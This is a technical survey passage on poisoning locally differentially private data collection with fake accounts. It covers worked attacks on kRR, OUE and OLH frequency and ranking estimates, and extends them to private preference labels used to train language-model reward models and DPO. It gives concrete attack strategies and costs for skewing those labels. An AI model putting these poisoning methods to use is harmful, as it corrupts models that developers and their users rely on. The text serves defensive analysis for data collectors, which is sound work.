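# Fake-User Poisoning of Privately Collected Preference Data: From Frequency Estimates to Reward Models

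## Private data collection, fake accounts and reward models

Local differential privacy (LDP) lets an organisation gather statistics from people who do not trust it. Each person's device adds random noise to an answer before sending it, so the collector never holds anyone's true answer. The collector knows how the noise is generated, so it can correct for it across many people's answers. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, list three large deployments: Google used LDP in Chrome to collect default homepages, Microsoft in Windows 10 to collect application usage, and Apple in iOS to identify popular emoji.

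The paper describes how someone who runs many accounts can abuse private data collection. The attacker doesn't add the expected noise and instead sends whatever reports help them most. The collector corrects all reports as if they were honest and noisy, which magnifies the effect of the dishonest ones.

Developers of language models ask people which of two responses to a prompt they prefer, then train on the answers. A choice between two replies to a medical or political question can reveal a good deal about the person choosing. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2024) worked out how to learn from such choices when each annotator adds noise to their answers before submitting them. Fake annotators could shift which responses the training rewards.

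### What the noise guarantees

The procedure that adds the noise is the randomiser. Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, give the standard definition. A randomiser A satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two possible true answers v₁ and v₂ and for every report y that A can produce,

Pr[A(v₁) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(v₂) = y].

Any report is at most e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under any other. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise and stronger privacy. At ε = 0 the reports carry no information. At ε = 1 the ratio can reach 2.7. At ε = 4 it can reach 55, and a yes-or-no answer then arrives unchanged about 98% of the time, which gives the individual little privacy. Wang and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if the collector is malicious and colludes with every other participant.

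### A survey with numbers

The oldest randomiser is randomised response, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. For a binary answer, it reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε+1) and the opposite answer otherwise.

Suppose a researcher asks 10,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax, and 3,000 of them have. Set ε at ln 3, about 1.1, so that e^ε is exactly 3. Each person's device keeps the true answer with probability 3/4 and flips it with probability 1/4. Call p the chance that an evader's report reads "yes" (0.75) and q the chance that a non-evader's report does (0.25). On average the researcher receives

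3,000 × 0.75 + 7,000 × 0.25 = 4,000

reports of "yes", a thousand too many. If nobody had evaded tax, 2,500 would have come in anyway, and if everybody had, only 7,500 would have. The noise squeezes a scale that should run from 0 to 10,000 into the stretch between 2,500 and 7,500. Subtracting nq, here 2,500, puts the zero back where it belongs. Dividing by p−q, here 0.5, stretches the scale to its proper length:

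(4,000 − 2,500) / 0.5 = 3,000.

Wang and colleagues proved that this estimate is right on average, and their variance formula gives the error added by the privacy noise. With these numbers, the standard deviation is about 87 people around the true 3,000. At ε = 0.5, it would be close to 200.

The factor 1/(p−q) is the report weight, which for randomised response equals c(ε) = (e^ε+1)/(e^ε−1). In the tax survey it is 2, so changing one report from "no" to "yes" raises the estimated number of evaders by two. The weight rises steeply as privacy gets stronger, from 1.04 at ε = 4 to 1.3 at ε = 2, 2.2 at ε = 1, 4.1 at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1.

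The correction adds (1−q)/(p−q) = 1.5 to the estimate for every "yes" and subtracts q/(p−q) = 0.5 for every "no". An honest evader sends "yes" three times in four and so adds 1 on average; an honest non-evader adds 0 on average. In input poisoning, a fake user who wants to raise the estimate lies about her answer but runs the randomiser as told, so she adds 1 on average, the same as an honest evader. In output poisoning, she skips the randomiser and sends "yes" outright, which always adds 1.5. At ε = 0.5 output poisoning adds 2.5, and at ε = 0.1 it adds 10.5. These figures are smaller than the report weight because the weight is the difference between the effects of a "yes" and a "no", while a new fake user adds a report rather than changing one.

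### Longer lists: kRR, OUE and OLH

Many questions have more than two answers. Suppose a keyboard company wants to know which of eight emoji, A to H, each person uses most. Let d be the number of items on the list, so d = 8 here. One user's emoji is C, and e^ε is again 3. Three standard protocols handle such questions. In all three, the device encodes the item, perturbs the encoded value and sends it to the collector, which aggregates the reports. A report supports an item if it counts as a vote for that item. The collector counts the reports that support each item, then applies the correction from the tax survey. Here p is the chance that a holder's report supports the item, and q is the chance that anyone else's does.

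In k-ary randomised response (kRR), the encoding leaves the letter C unchanged. The device sends the true letter with probability e^ε/(e^ε+d−1), which is 3/10 here, and each of the seven other letters with probability 1/(e^ε+d−1), or 1/10. A report supports only the letter it contains.

Optimized unary encoding (OUE) turns C into eight bits with a single 1 in third place, 00100000. The device then randomizes each bit independently, keeping the 1 with probability 1/2 and turning each 0 into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε+1), which is 1/4. If it sends 01100010, the collector counts that report as support for B, C and G. Wang and colleagues derived this as the best split of the privacy budget, even though it loses the true bit half the time. There is one 1 to preserve and there are many 0s, so nearly all of the budget should go towards keeping the 0s unchanged.

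With optimized local hashing (OLH), the device first picks a random hash function, a rule that sorts the items into e^ε+1 buckets, four in this case. It keeps the number of the bucket containing its user's emoji with probability 1/2 and otherwise switches to one of the other three, each with probability 1/6. It then sends the number along with the rule. If the rule puts C and E in bucket 2, a report of bucket 2 supports both. Averaged over the random rules, a report from someone whose emoji is not C still supports C a quarter of the time, so p and q are the same as for OUE.

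| With d = 8 and e^ε = 3 | kRR | OUE | OLH |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device sends | one letter | eight bits | a hash rule and a bucket number |
| p | e^ε/(e^ε+d−1) = 0.3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| q | 1/(e^ε+d−1) = 0.1 | 1/(e^ε+1) = 0.25 | 1/(e^ε+1) = 0.25 |
| Report weight, 1/(p−q) | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Approximate error variance per person | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

For this list, kRR gives the most accurate estimates, but its reports also carry the most weight, so a collector cannot judge exposure to fake accounts from accuracy. kRR's estimation error and report weight both grow with the list. With a thousand emoji, its report weight would be 501, while that of OUE and OLH would stay at 4 for a list of any length.

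Wang and colleagues used the comparison to recommend kRR when d is below 3e^ε+2, OUE above that, and OLH when the list is so long that sending d bits per person takes too much communication. Their threshold relies on an approximation that drops part of the variance. Fang, Chen and Liu (2025) restored the missing term in *Further Study on Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* and got d ≈ 2.41e^ε+2.56. This lowers the threshold from 11 items to a little under 10 in the emoji example, and from about 166 to about 134 at ε = 4. They also stress the computation OLH requires of the collector, who has to evaluate a hash function once for every pair of user and item. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) gives a related asymptotic result, that kRR does about as well as any randomiser can when privacy is weak but falls behind when privacy is strong.

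A preference label has only two values, so d = 2 and kRR is the same as randomised response. Wang and colleagues found that its variance in this case is exactly a quarter of OUE's or OLH's. This makes randomised response the natural choice for preference labels, and Chowdhury and colleagues use it.

### One attacker, many accounts

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* gave that name to the forging of many identities by one party. Each forged account is a Sybil, or fake user. The paper concerns peer-to-peer networks, which keep copies of a file on several machines for safety and lose that safety if those machines are really one. It concludes that unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different participant, the attack is always possible except under conditions that no large system meets. Douceur considered making every newcomer solve a puzzle or store a large block of data,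 and showed that this limits an attacker only if all newcomers take the test at the same moment. If they take it one after another, a single attacker can pass it as often as it likes. Annotators join one after another, so such a test would not stop one person from opening many accounts. A qualification quiz may screen for competence, but it does not show whether two accounts belong to the same person. Payroll records and identity checks come closer to showing this, because they bring in the outside authority that Douceur's argument calls for. Identities are cheap where the only barrier is an email address or a phone number. Cao and colleagues cite underground prices of $0.004 to $0.03 for a Hotmail account and $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account.

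Fake accounts (Sybils) can distort any open poll, but a collector of noisy reports is a better target than most because correcting for the noise also amplifies false reports. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains why. Local differential privacy (LDP) requires each message to be almost independent of the sender's data, so even a large change in what people think produces only a small change in the mix of messages. To detect the large change, the collector has to react strongly to the small one, which an attacker can produce directly. If a trusted curator instead sees the raw answers and adds noise only to the totals, m liars among n participants can shift the proportions by about m/n, which Cheu and colleagues treat as the baseline an attack has to beat. They proved that every LDP protocol that averages yes-or-no answers in one round,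 not just randomised response, has roughly the same extra exposure.

The noise also prevents the collector from telling whether any single report is false. In the tax survey, the privacy guarantee requires that an honest person could have sent any of the possible reports, whatever their true answer. Asking the same person again would further weaken that person's privacy. The randomiser runs on the user's own device, so Cao and colleagues assume that an attacker knows the list of items, the parameters and which reports support which items, and can send any value the protocol allows.

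### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses from a language model, and a label marking which response a person prefers. Lambert's textbook on the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), gives the reason for collecting these comparisons. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better. The label is relative, so both responses may be wrong or both may be fine.

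Developers get these labels from both hired workers and ordinary users. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert describes, a labeller talked with the model and then rated their preference between two replies on an eight-point scale, but training used only which reply they preferred. Companies usually buy such work from data vendors. A smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000, with weekly deliveries and much of the early data discarded. Developers also collect choices from users. ChatGPT has shown people two replies side by side, and the public website Arena lets visitors vote between anonymous models. Some of that data is used only for evaluation, and Lambert says that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. The difference matters greatly to an attacker, who would need only an account to submit labels as a user but would have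 to be hired to submit them as a professional. Honest labels are also noisy. The two ChatGPT replies that Lambert reproduces are so similar in content that either choice would be reasonable, so a dishonest label on such a pair would not stand out.

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response i a positive strength sᵢ and sets the probability that a person prefers i to j at

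P(i preferred to j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Writing each strength as e^r, where r is a score that can take any value, turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Only the difference between two responses' scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. If the scores are equal, people are equally likely to choose either response. If they differ by 1, 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, and if they differ by 2, 88% do.

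A reward model is a network that produces these scores. Developers typically start from a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response together. For each comparison in the dataset they compute the score of the chosen response and of the rejected one, and then adjust the network to make the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

as small as possible on average. This is ordinary maximum likelihood: it looks for the scores under which the observed labels were most probable. Lambert notes that developers commonly pass through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

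The loss also determines how strongly a single label can affect the gap between two scores. Each label pushes the gap in its own direction, with a gradient equal in size to the probability that the model currently gives the opposite choice. If 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 prefer the first, the gap settles at about 1, where the 73 labels pushing with 0.27 each balance the 27 pushing with 0.73 each. A label that contradicts a settled ordering therefore pushes harder than one that confirms it, though never with more than 1. Real datasets usually have many pairs with few labels each, and because a single network scores all of them, a label on one prompt also changes the scores on others. Frequency estimates have no such spillover, so a collector cannot directly apply the survey arithmetic to a reward model.

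Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on the same comparisons but replaces each score with a scaled measure of how much more likely the language model makes a response than a frozen reference copy does. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss directly to the language model, so fake labels affect it without a separate reward model that the collector could test first.

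Someone planning a private collection of comparisons knows the design (who labels, how many labels each person may give, where the noise goes in), the privacy budget ε, and the pool from which the annotators come. From these, the collector has to estimate what share β of all labels would have to come from fake users to change the trained model in a way that matters, and then how much an attacker would have to spend to reach that share. An attacker needs nβ/(1−β) fake labels to reach a share β when there are n honest ones, so a 5% share with 10,000 honest labels takes 526 fake labels. If the design allows one label per account and joining requires only a phone-verified Google account, the 526 accounts would cost between $16 and $263 at the prices that Cao and colleagues cite. The cost would be different if the attacker had to place enough people inside a vendor's workforce to supply the same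 number of labels.

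## How far fake users move a frequency estimate

In the tax survey, a fake "yes" added 1.5 to the estimate, while an honest evader added 1 on average. Cao and colleagues analyzed an attacker who sends thousands of such fake reports about a longer list of items. The attacker adds m fake accounts to n honest users to make r chosen items, the targets, look more popular. For example, a developer might want its app near the top of a usage chart, or a criminal might want a phishing page to pass for a common Chrome homepage. Cao and colleagues measure the attack's success by its overall gain, which is the sum of the expected increases in the targets' estimated frequencies. Frequencies are shares of users, so a gain of 0.1 makes the targets look ten percentage points more popular in total.

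### Three ways to use a fake account

In the crudest attack, each fake user sends a report chosen at random from all possible reports, without regard to the targets. In the random-item attack, which is a form of input poisoning, each fake user picks one of the targets and runs the randomiser on it, as an honest user with that item would.

The maximal gain attack is the strongest form of output poisoning. Each fake user skips the randomiser and sends a report that supports as many targets as the protocol allows. Under kRR, a report names a single item, so she names any one of the targets. Under OUE, she sends a bit string with a 1 at every target. Under OLH, she looks for a hash rule that puts all the targets in the same bucket, then sends that rule with the bucket's number.

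An OUE report with ones only at the targets would look odd, so the attacker pads it. With 102 items and ε = 1, an honest report contains about 28 ones, so an attacker with ten targets adds 17 ones at random among the other items. The padding doesn't weaken the attack, because it doesn't change the targets' counts.

### Deriving the gain

As in the tax survey, each report that supports an item contributes (1−q)/(p−q) and every other report −q/(p−q); the estimated frequency is the average. Honest contributions average out to fₜ, the item's true share among honest users. If a fraction sₜ of the fake reports support the item, the fake contributions average (sₜ−q)/(p−q). With a fake share β, the expected estimate after the attack is

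(1−β) · fₜ + β · (sₜ − q)/(p − q).

Subtracting fₜ and adding up over the r targets gives the overall gain:

G = β · [(s − rq)/(p − q) − f].

Here s is the average number of targets that a fake report supports, and f is the targets' combined true share. Once the attacker has the accounts, they can choose only s. Whatever the honest users hold, the best fake report is the one that supports the most targets, so the attacker needs no information about those users.

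In the random-item attack, a fake report supports the chosen target with probability p and each other target with probability q, so s = p + (r−1)q and the gain shrinks to β(1−f). This gain doesn't depend on the privacy budget, because a fake user counts for no more than an honest user who holds the target. Fake users would achieve the same gain in a survey with no privacy protection.

Cao and colleagues obtained the following gains. The bottom row separates what lying would achieve anyway from what only output poisoning adds.

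| Attack | kRR | OUE and OLH |
|---|---|---|
| Random report | β(r/d − f) | OUE: β(r − f); OLH: −βf |
| Random item | β(1 − f) | β(1 − f) |
| Maximal gain | β(1 − f) + β(d − r)/(e^ε − 1) | β(1 − f) + β(2r − 1) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1) |

Random reports work surprisingly well against OUE. An honest device reports its user's 1 as a 1 only half the time, so a string of coin flips has the same chance of a 1 at each position as a report from someone who holds that item. Each random report therefore counts, on average, as one holder of every item on the list. When the attacker has several targets, random reports raise their estimates more than claiming to hold one target and then following the protocol.

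### Where the extra gain comes from

With a single target, the extra gain comes entirely from the report weight, 1/(p−q). The randomiser stops a share 1−p of the liars' reports from supporting the target. If fake users skip the randomiser, those reports support the target too, so the extra gain is β(1−p)/(p−q). With 102 items and ε = 1, an honest kRR report names the user's own item less than 3% of the time, and the collector gives each report a weight of about 60. A fake user who always names the target therefore adds about 59 more to its estimated count than a liar does on average. Under OUE, the weight is 4.3 and the difference is only about 2.2.

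When there are several targets, the effect of a fake report also depends on how many of them it can support. An OUE or OLH report can support them all, and at ε = 1 each additional target adds 3.2 to the report's total effect. Under kRR, adding targets slightly lowers the total, because a report can support only one target and the correction subtracts 0.58 from each of the others.

The extra gain disappears if honest users add no noise themselves. *Fully Oblivious Differential Privacy for Frequency Estimation in the Augmented Shuffle Model* (2026) describes a system in which users send their items unaltered to an intermediary called a shuffler. Fake users then have no randomiser to skip, so their maximal gain is the same as with input poisoning.

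### A worked case with census data

Cao and colleagues tested the attacks on IPUMS, a file of 2017 US census records covering 389,894 people and 102 cities, and treated each person's city as the item. They chose ten target cities, set ε to 1 and added about 20,500 fake accounts, so that 5% of all users were fake.

For kRR, the formula gives an output-poisoning part of 0.05 × 92/1.718, or 2.68. For OUE and OLH, it gives 0.05 × 19 + 2 × 0.05 × 10/1.718, or 1.53. Lying adds at most another 0.05.

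| Protocol | From lying | Added by output poisoning | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kRR | 0.05 | 2.68 | 2.73 | 2.72 |
| OUE | 0.05 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| OLH | 0.05 | 1.53 | 1.58 | 1.18 |

The predictions leave out the term βf, which would lower each by a twentieth of the targets' true share. For kRR and OUE, the predictions and measurements agree almost exactly. Lying accounts for only about 2% of the kRR gain and 3% of the OUE gain, so one fake report produces as much gain as about 55 liars under kRR and 32 under OUE.

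A gain above 1 is impossible for real shares, since ten cities together cannot account for more than 100% of users. The estimator can produce one because its results are not limited to values between 0 and 1. Under kRR, the estimates for all the cities still add up to exactly 1, so the targets' gain is offset by losses in the other 92. Each of those estimates falls by about three percentage points, often below zero. A collector who looks at the raw estimates would notice these negative values. Rescaling the estimates into valid shares reduces the gain but does not eliminate it.

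The attack also moves the estimate far more than ordinary sampling error does. Cao and colleagues tested it on a synthetic dataset of a million users and 1,024 items, with one target and the same β and ε. They found gains of 1,600 times the standard deviation of an estimate without fake users for kRR, and 82 times for OUE and OLH.

### Why OLH falls short of its formula

The formula for OLH assumes that each fake user can find a hash rule that puts all ten targets in one bucket. In the experiment, each fake user tried 1,000 random rules and kept the best. The number of buckets should be e^ε+1, or 3.7, which Cao and colleagues rounded up to 4. A rule that assigns items at random to four buckets puts all ten targets together once in 4⁹ tries, or about once in 262,000, so a search of 1,000 rules will almost never find one that does.

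The size of the shortfall fits this explanation. Among 1,000 random rules, the fullest bucket holds 7.9 of the ten targets on average. Putting s = 7.9 into the formula for G, with p and q for four buckets, gives a gain of 1.20, close to the measured 1.18. With five targets, the chance that a random rule puts them all in one bucket rises to one in 256, and Cao and colleagues found that the gain approached its theoretical value after several hundred tries.

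Rounding up the number of buckets in fact makes OLH a little more exposed than the table suggests. Arcolezi and Gambs (2025), in *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, write the maximal gain for OUE and OLH in terms of p and q:

β · [r(1 − q)/(p − q) − f].

With four buckets this comes to 1.66, not 1.58, and a collector should plan for 1.66. A computer can test 262,000 rules per account in well under a second with a fast hash function, so the measured 1.18 reflects how long the attacker searched rather than any protection from the protocol.

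### Choosing a protocol with the attacker in mind

Cao and colleagues used the gain formulas to show that kRR is the most exposed of the three protocols whenever the list has more than (2r−1)(e^ε−1)+3r items. For ten targets and ε = 1, the threshold is about 63, well below the census file's 102 cities. For a single target, the threshold is e^ε+2, or about 4.7 at the same ε.

The threshold for accuracy is higher. At ε = 1, kRR gives the most accurate estimates for lists of up to nine or ten items. So for lists of five to nine items, the most accurate protocol is also the one that a single-target attacker can exploit most. This conflict doesn't arise for two-way answers, where randomised response has the smallest error and a fake report adds exactly half as much to the estimate as it would under OUE or OLH.

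### Getting items onto a list of favourites

Sometimes the collector needs only the k most popular items, called heavy hitters, from a very long list. Estimating every item's frequency would take too long, so protocols narrow the list in stages. Cao and colleagues attacked the Prefix Extending Method, which writes each item as a string of bits and divides the users into groups. The first group uses OLH to report only the opening bits of its items. The collector keeps the k most common openings, the next group reports slightly longer ones, and the process repeats until the openings are whole items.

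At each stage, the fake users in the group apply the maximal gain attack to the first bits of their targets. With 5% fake users, all ten targets reached the top 20, where none had been before. The same share was also enough to put ten targets in the top 15, or fifteen in the top 20. Lying and random reports put no targets on the list, even with 10% fake users.

The gap arises because liars have to divide their weight among the targets, whereas a maximal gain report supports most or all of them at once. With a 5% fake share and ten targets, lying raises each target by about half a percentage point. In the census example, maximal gain reports raised each target by 12 to 16 points. The privacy budget made almost no difference to the success rate here, presumably because the attack already succeeded every time.

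### Limits that hold for every one-round protocol

The results so far concern three protocols. Cheu and colleagues proved bounds for all one-round protocols, and these leave a collector little room to design a better one. Their attacker controls m of the n participants and tries to make the estimate as wrong as possible, without favouring any particular item. For yes-or-no data, sending arbitrary messages can shift the result by an amount of order m/(εn) when ε is small, compared with m/n for lying, which they call input manipulation.

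Suppose 10,000 people answer through randomised response at ε = 0.5, and 500 of them are fake users who always send "yes". The honest 9,500 are evenly split, so about 4,750 of them report "yes" and the collector receives about 5,250 "yes" reports. An entirely honest population would also produce 5,250 on average if 60.2% of its members held the answer "yes". The two situations yield nearly the same reports, so no method of analysis can reliably tell them apart. If the 500 fake users had been liars instead of output poisoners, the population would have appeared to be 52.5% "yes".

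To extend this to other protocols, Cheu and colleagues used an earlier result about yes/no answers, which showed that any ε-LDP randomiser behaves like randomised response followed by further processing that does not use the true answer. The attacker can start from a "yes" and carry out that processing, so an attack on randomised response can be turned into an attack on any other ε-LDP protocol.

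For a list of d items, the damage, which Cheu and colleagues measure as the total error over all items, can reach order m√d/(εn), apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of n. The attacker picks half of the items at random and tries to make that half look more popular. The protocol's designer could not know which half the attacker would pick. For a typical choice, the messages from people whose items are in different halves differ very little, as if those people had answered "which half?" with a privacy budget of only about ε/√d. Substituting that budget into the bound for yes-or-no data gives the result.

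In *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021) removed the logarithmic factor for a stronger attacker, who sees every honest message before choosing which to replace. They also found a similar amplification when users add no noise but can each send only a few bits. Like noise, short messages leave the collector with little information per person.

These bounds imply a breakdown point, the share of corrupted users beyond which no protocol can guarantee a meaningful estimate. For yes-or-no data, it is of order ε. With randomised response, an evenly split population looks unanimous when the corrupted share is exactly 1/c(ε), which is 46% at ε = 1, 24% at ε = 0.5 and 5% at ε = 0.1. For the distribution over d items, the breakdown point is of order ε/√d, again apart from a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.5 and 10,000 items, that is about 0.5%, but only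 as a rough guide, because the theory doesn't fix the constant.

### What "any non-interactive protocol" covers

Cheu and colleagues' bounds apply to any non-interactive protocol, in which each user sends one message that depends on their own data and possibly on random numbers everyone can see. Different users may run different randomisers. The collector may process the messages in any way, including discarding outliers, so the bounds hold even if it uses robust statistics.

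A preference project that assigns its comparisons in advance and takes one noisy label from each annotator fits this description. It excludes projects that use early labels to decide what to ask later annotators, and the theorems don't establish how vulnerable those projects are. The theorems also assume that the collector sees only the messages, has no outside evidence about the accounts and uses no cryptographic method to force them to run the randomiser properly.

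The proofs require at least 931 users, of whom the attacker controls no more than an eighth. For longer lists, they also require ε below 1 and a long enough list relative to the other quantities. These conditions are mild for a large collection. But the theorems guarantee only a small probability of a large error (1 in 78 in the yes-or-no case), so they are better evidence of how exposure grows than of its exact size.

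Within these limits, the choice of protocol still matters when the list of items is long. Cheu and colleagues compare two versions of a protocol that randomly splits the items into two groups for each user. The user then sends a noisy bit indicating which group contains their item. If the collector draws the split, the attacker can cause an error of order m√d/(εn), the best possible up to a logarithmic factor. If users draw their own splits, results without fake users stay the same, but the attacker can cause an error of order md/(εn), because fake users can choose splits that put all their targets in one group.

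In the census example, if the collector drew the splits, the ten-target gain would fall to about 0.27, compared with 1.58 for OUE, but the estimate would be somewhat noisier. A random split usually separates the targets, so a fake user who pushes some of them up pushes the others down. In experiments on numerical data, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also found that hashing protocols resisted attack better when the server picked the hash function than when users did (*On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes*). More buckets made the protocols less robust, which agrees with the effect of rounding up in OLH.

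### Stronger privacy, weaker security

Stronger privacy gives fake users more influence because the report weight grows as ε shrinks. Cao and colleagues proved that the maximal gain rises as ε falls for all three of their protocols. Arcolezi and Gambs point out that a smaller ε also increases the ordinary estimation error.

The trade-off is steeper for some protocols than for others. The table applies the gain formulas to a 5% share of fake users, again omitting the small term βf from the two census columns. The last column is for a yes-or-no question on which honest users are evenly split.

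| Privacy budget | kRR, 10 targets among 102 items | OUE, 10 targets among 102 items | Randomised response, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 43.8 | 10.5 | 0.50 |
| ε = 0.5 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| ε = 1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0.054 |
| ε = 2 | 0.77 | 1.16 | 0.033 |
| ε = 4 | 0.14 | 1.02 | 0.026 |
| Lying alone, any ε | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

As a larger ε weakens privacy, the shift that fake users can cause under kRR and randomised response falls close to what they could cause by plain lying. Under OUE, the shift levels off at about 1.0, twenty times the plain-lying level. Even when ε is large, an honest OUE report sends the true item's bit as 0 half the time. The collector corrects for this by counting each 1 about double, and a fake report can contain ten 1s. Raising ε would therefore do little to protect a collector who uses OUE on a long list and expects an attacker with many targets.

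For yes-or-no answers, output poisoning is mainly a danger when ε is below 1. At ε = 2, it moves an even split by 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for lying. At ε = 0.1, the same fake accounts move it by 50 points, which makes an evenly divided population look unanimous.

*Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite relationship. It studied an attacker who wants to set an estimated mean and variance to chosen values. For instance, a company might survey its customers' incomes while a rival tries to make them look like a particular poorer group. The attacker estimates the honest total from earlier published results, works out what the fake reports must add up to, and sends those reports directly. As ε grew, the estimates landed closer to the attacker's chosen values, so stronger privacy went with better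 security. The paper calls this security–privacy consistency.

Both findings are correct because the attackers have different goals. A large report weight helps an attacker who wants to push an estimate as far as possible, but an attacker who wants to hit an exact value is hindered by the honest users' noise, which makes the final estimate vary in a way that no attacker can cancel. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacker's goal decides which relationship holds.

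The exception gives a collector little protection. In a test on the pensions of 97,220 retired San Francisco employees, with one fake account for every ten honest ones, the attack at ε = 0.1 still came within 2.2% of the chosen mean and 4% of the chosen variance. For one of the two protocols attacked, a version of randomised response for numbers, the paper's own conditions also imply that a smaller ε lets the same accounts reach more distant targets. Stronger privacy there makes the attack slightly less precise but widens its range, which matters far more to an attacker who only wants one answer to overtake another.

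The trade-off also depends on the collector scaling up the reports. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) tested protocols for collecting people's routes and found no single pattern. In two of the protocols, users send whole routes straight to the server, and output poisoning worked equally well at every ε. Another protocol showed the familiar trade-off. Input poisoning worked better as ε grew, because less noise was then added to the false route.

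## How many fake users it takes to change a ranking

Cao and colleagues measured an attack by how many percentage points it adds to its targets' estimated frequencies. Many collectors use their estimates only to rank items, and an attacker then cares only about which item ranks higher. Suppose 3% of users have one app and 4% have its competitor. Fake users who raise the first app's estimate to 3.9% don't change the ranking. A few more raise it past 4% and put it ahead, but adding others after that has no further effect unless the app can also overtake another one.

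Pushing an item down takes more planning than pushing one up. A fake user can only vote for items, not against them, so the attacker has to lift competitors past the target. There may be a hundred competitors, some just behind the target and others far behind, and fake users assigned to one that never catches up have no effect on the target's rank.

Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, worked out how to allocate a limited number of fake users to change a ranking. They count overtakings, meaning pairs in which a non-target item ranks below a target before the attack and above it afterwards. Only non-target items that start below at least one target are useful to the attacker. These are called effective attack items, or rivals for short.

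### The price of an overtaking

The collector's correction subtracts the same amount from every item's count and multiplies the result by the same report weight, so it never changes the order. The attacker can ignore it and work with the raw counts. If n honest users take part and nᵥ of them hold item v, the expected number of reports that support v is

nq + nᵥ(p − q).

The first term is the same for every item. If a target has nₜ holders and a rival has nₐ, the average gap between their counts is therefore

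(p − q)(nₜ − nₐ).

The attack cost, as Zhan and colleagues call it, is the number of fake users needed to change a ranking. Each fake report that supports the rival but not the target narrows the gap between them by one. With input poisoning, where fake users lie about their preference but still run the randomiser, a report narrows the gap by only p−q on average, so the attack needs nₜ − nₐ fake users. Skipping the randomiser divides that number by the report weight.

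Under kRR, a report supports a single item, so the attacker has to decide how many fake users to give each rival. There are too many possible assignments to try them all, so Zhan and colleagues use a greedy rule. The attacker calculates how many fake users each rival needs to pass the nearest target above it. The attacker then gives the rival that needs the fewest that many fake users, recalculates how many it needs to pass the next target up, and repeats until the fake users run out.

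For example, in a list of 100 items at ε = 1, p−q is about 0.017. Ignoring noise in the honest reports for now, suppose the two targets have 5,000 and 3,000 holders. Rival A has 4,400, B has 2,800, C has 1,500, and the other 95 items have fewer than C. Moving B past the lower target takes the fewest fake reports, 4. Moving A past the higher target takes 11, and moving C past the lower one takes 26. An attacker with 41 fake users can therefore move all three rivals past these targets. If the same 41 fake users reported non-target items at random, they would almost certainly achieve none of these changes.

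The greedy rule can miss a more efficient choice because it looks only one step ahead. Suppose one rival is 40 reports behind its only target, while another is 50 behind its first target, with a second target 20 reports beyond the first and a third 30 beyond the second. The rule starts with the first rival, although 100 reports for the second would achieve three overtakings. Zhan and colleagues argue that such cases matter little, since noise evens out the gaps and targets rarely sit next to each other, and they describe the rule as near-optimal. But their argument concerns overtakings per fake user. An attacker with a fixed number of accounts may also have some left over, too few for another overtaking. A collector should treat the gains from this attack as a minimum.

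Under OUE, one report can support every rival. The most damaging report has a 1 for each rival and a 0 for each target, but then all the fake users would send nearly the same string, usually with far more ones than an honest report has. Zhan and colleagues therefore limit each fake report to the honest average, which is about 27 ones for 100 items at ε = 1. The attacker assigns those ones to the rivals that need the fewest fake reports to overtake a target, sends enough copies for the first of them to overtake, then recalculates how many reports each rival needs and chooses again. Overcoming a gap of 1,000 people takes 231 reports, compared with 17 under kRR, because OUE shrinks honest gaps less, but the same 231 reports also lift 26 other rivals.

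Under OLH, the attacker looks for a hash rule with a bucket that contains no targets and many rivals that take few fake users to move. Zhan and colleagues take the reciprocal of that number for each rival, add up the reciprocals in each bucket, and choose the bucket with the highest total. With four buckets and ten targets, a given bucket misses every target about 6% of the time, so about 22 of the 400 buckets in a hundred random rules contain no targets. Such a bucket is far easier to find than one containing all ten targets, which the maximal gain attack looks for. Zhan and colleagues found that 100 rules were enough, and choosing among them took less than 40 milliseconds.

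### Noise can reverse the order without an attacker

Suppose 100,000 honest users report on 100 items through kRR at ε = 1. Of these users, 2,000 hold the target item and 1,000 hold a rival. On average, the target receives 1,017 reports and the rival receives 1,000. All but about 50 of the target's reports come from users who hold other items, so a gap of 1,000 users shrinks to 17 reports. Seventeen fake users can close that gap, whereas a survey without privacy noise would require 1,000.

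That calculation uses averages, and the actual counts vary. The variance of an item's count is

nᵥp(1−p) + (n−nᵥ)q(1−q),

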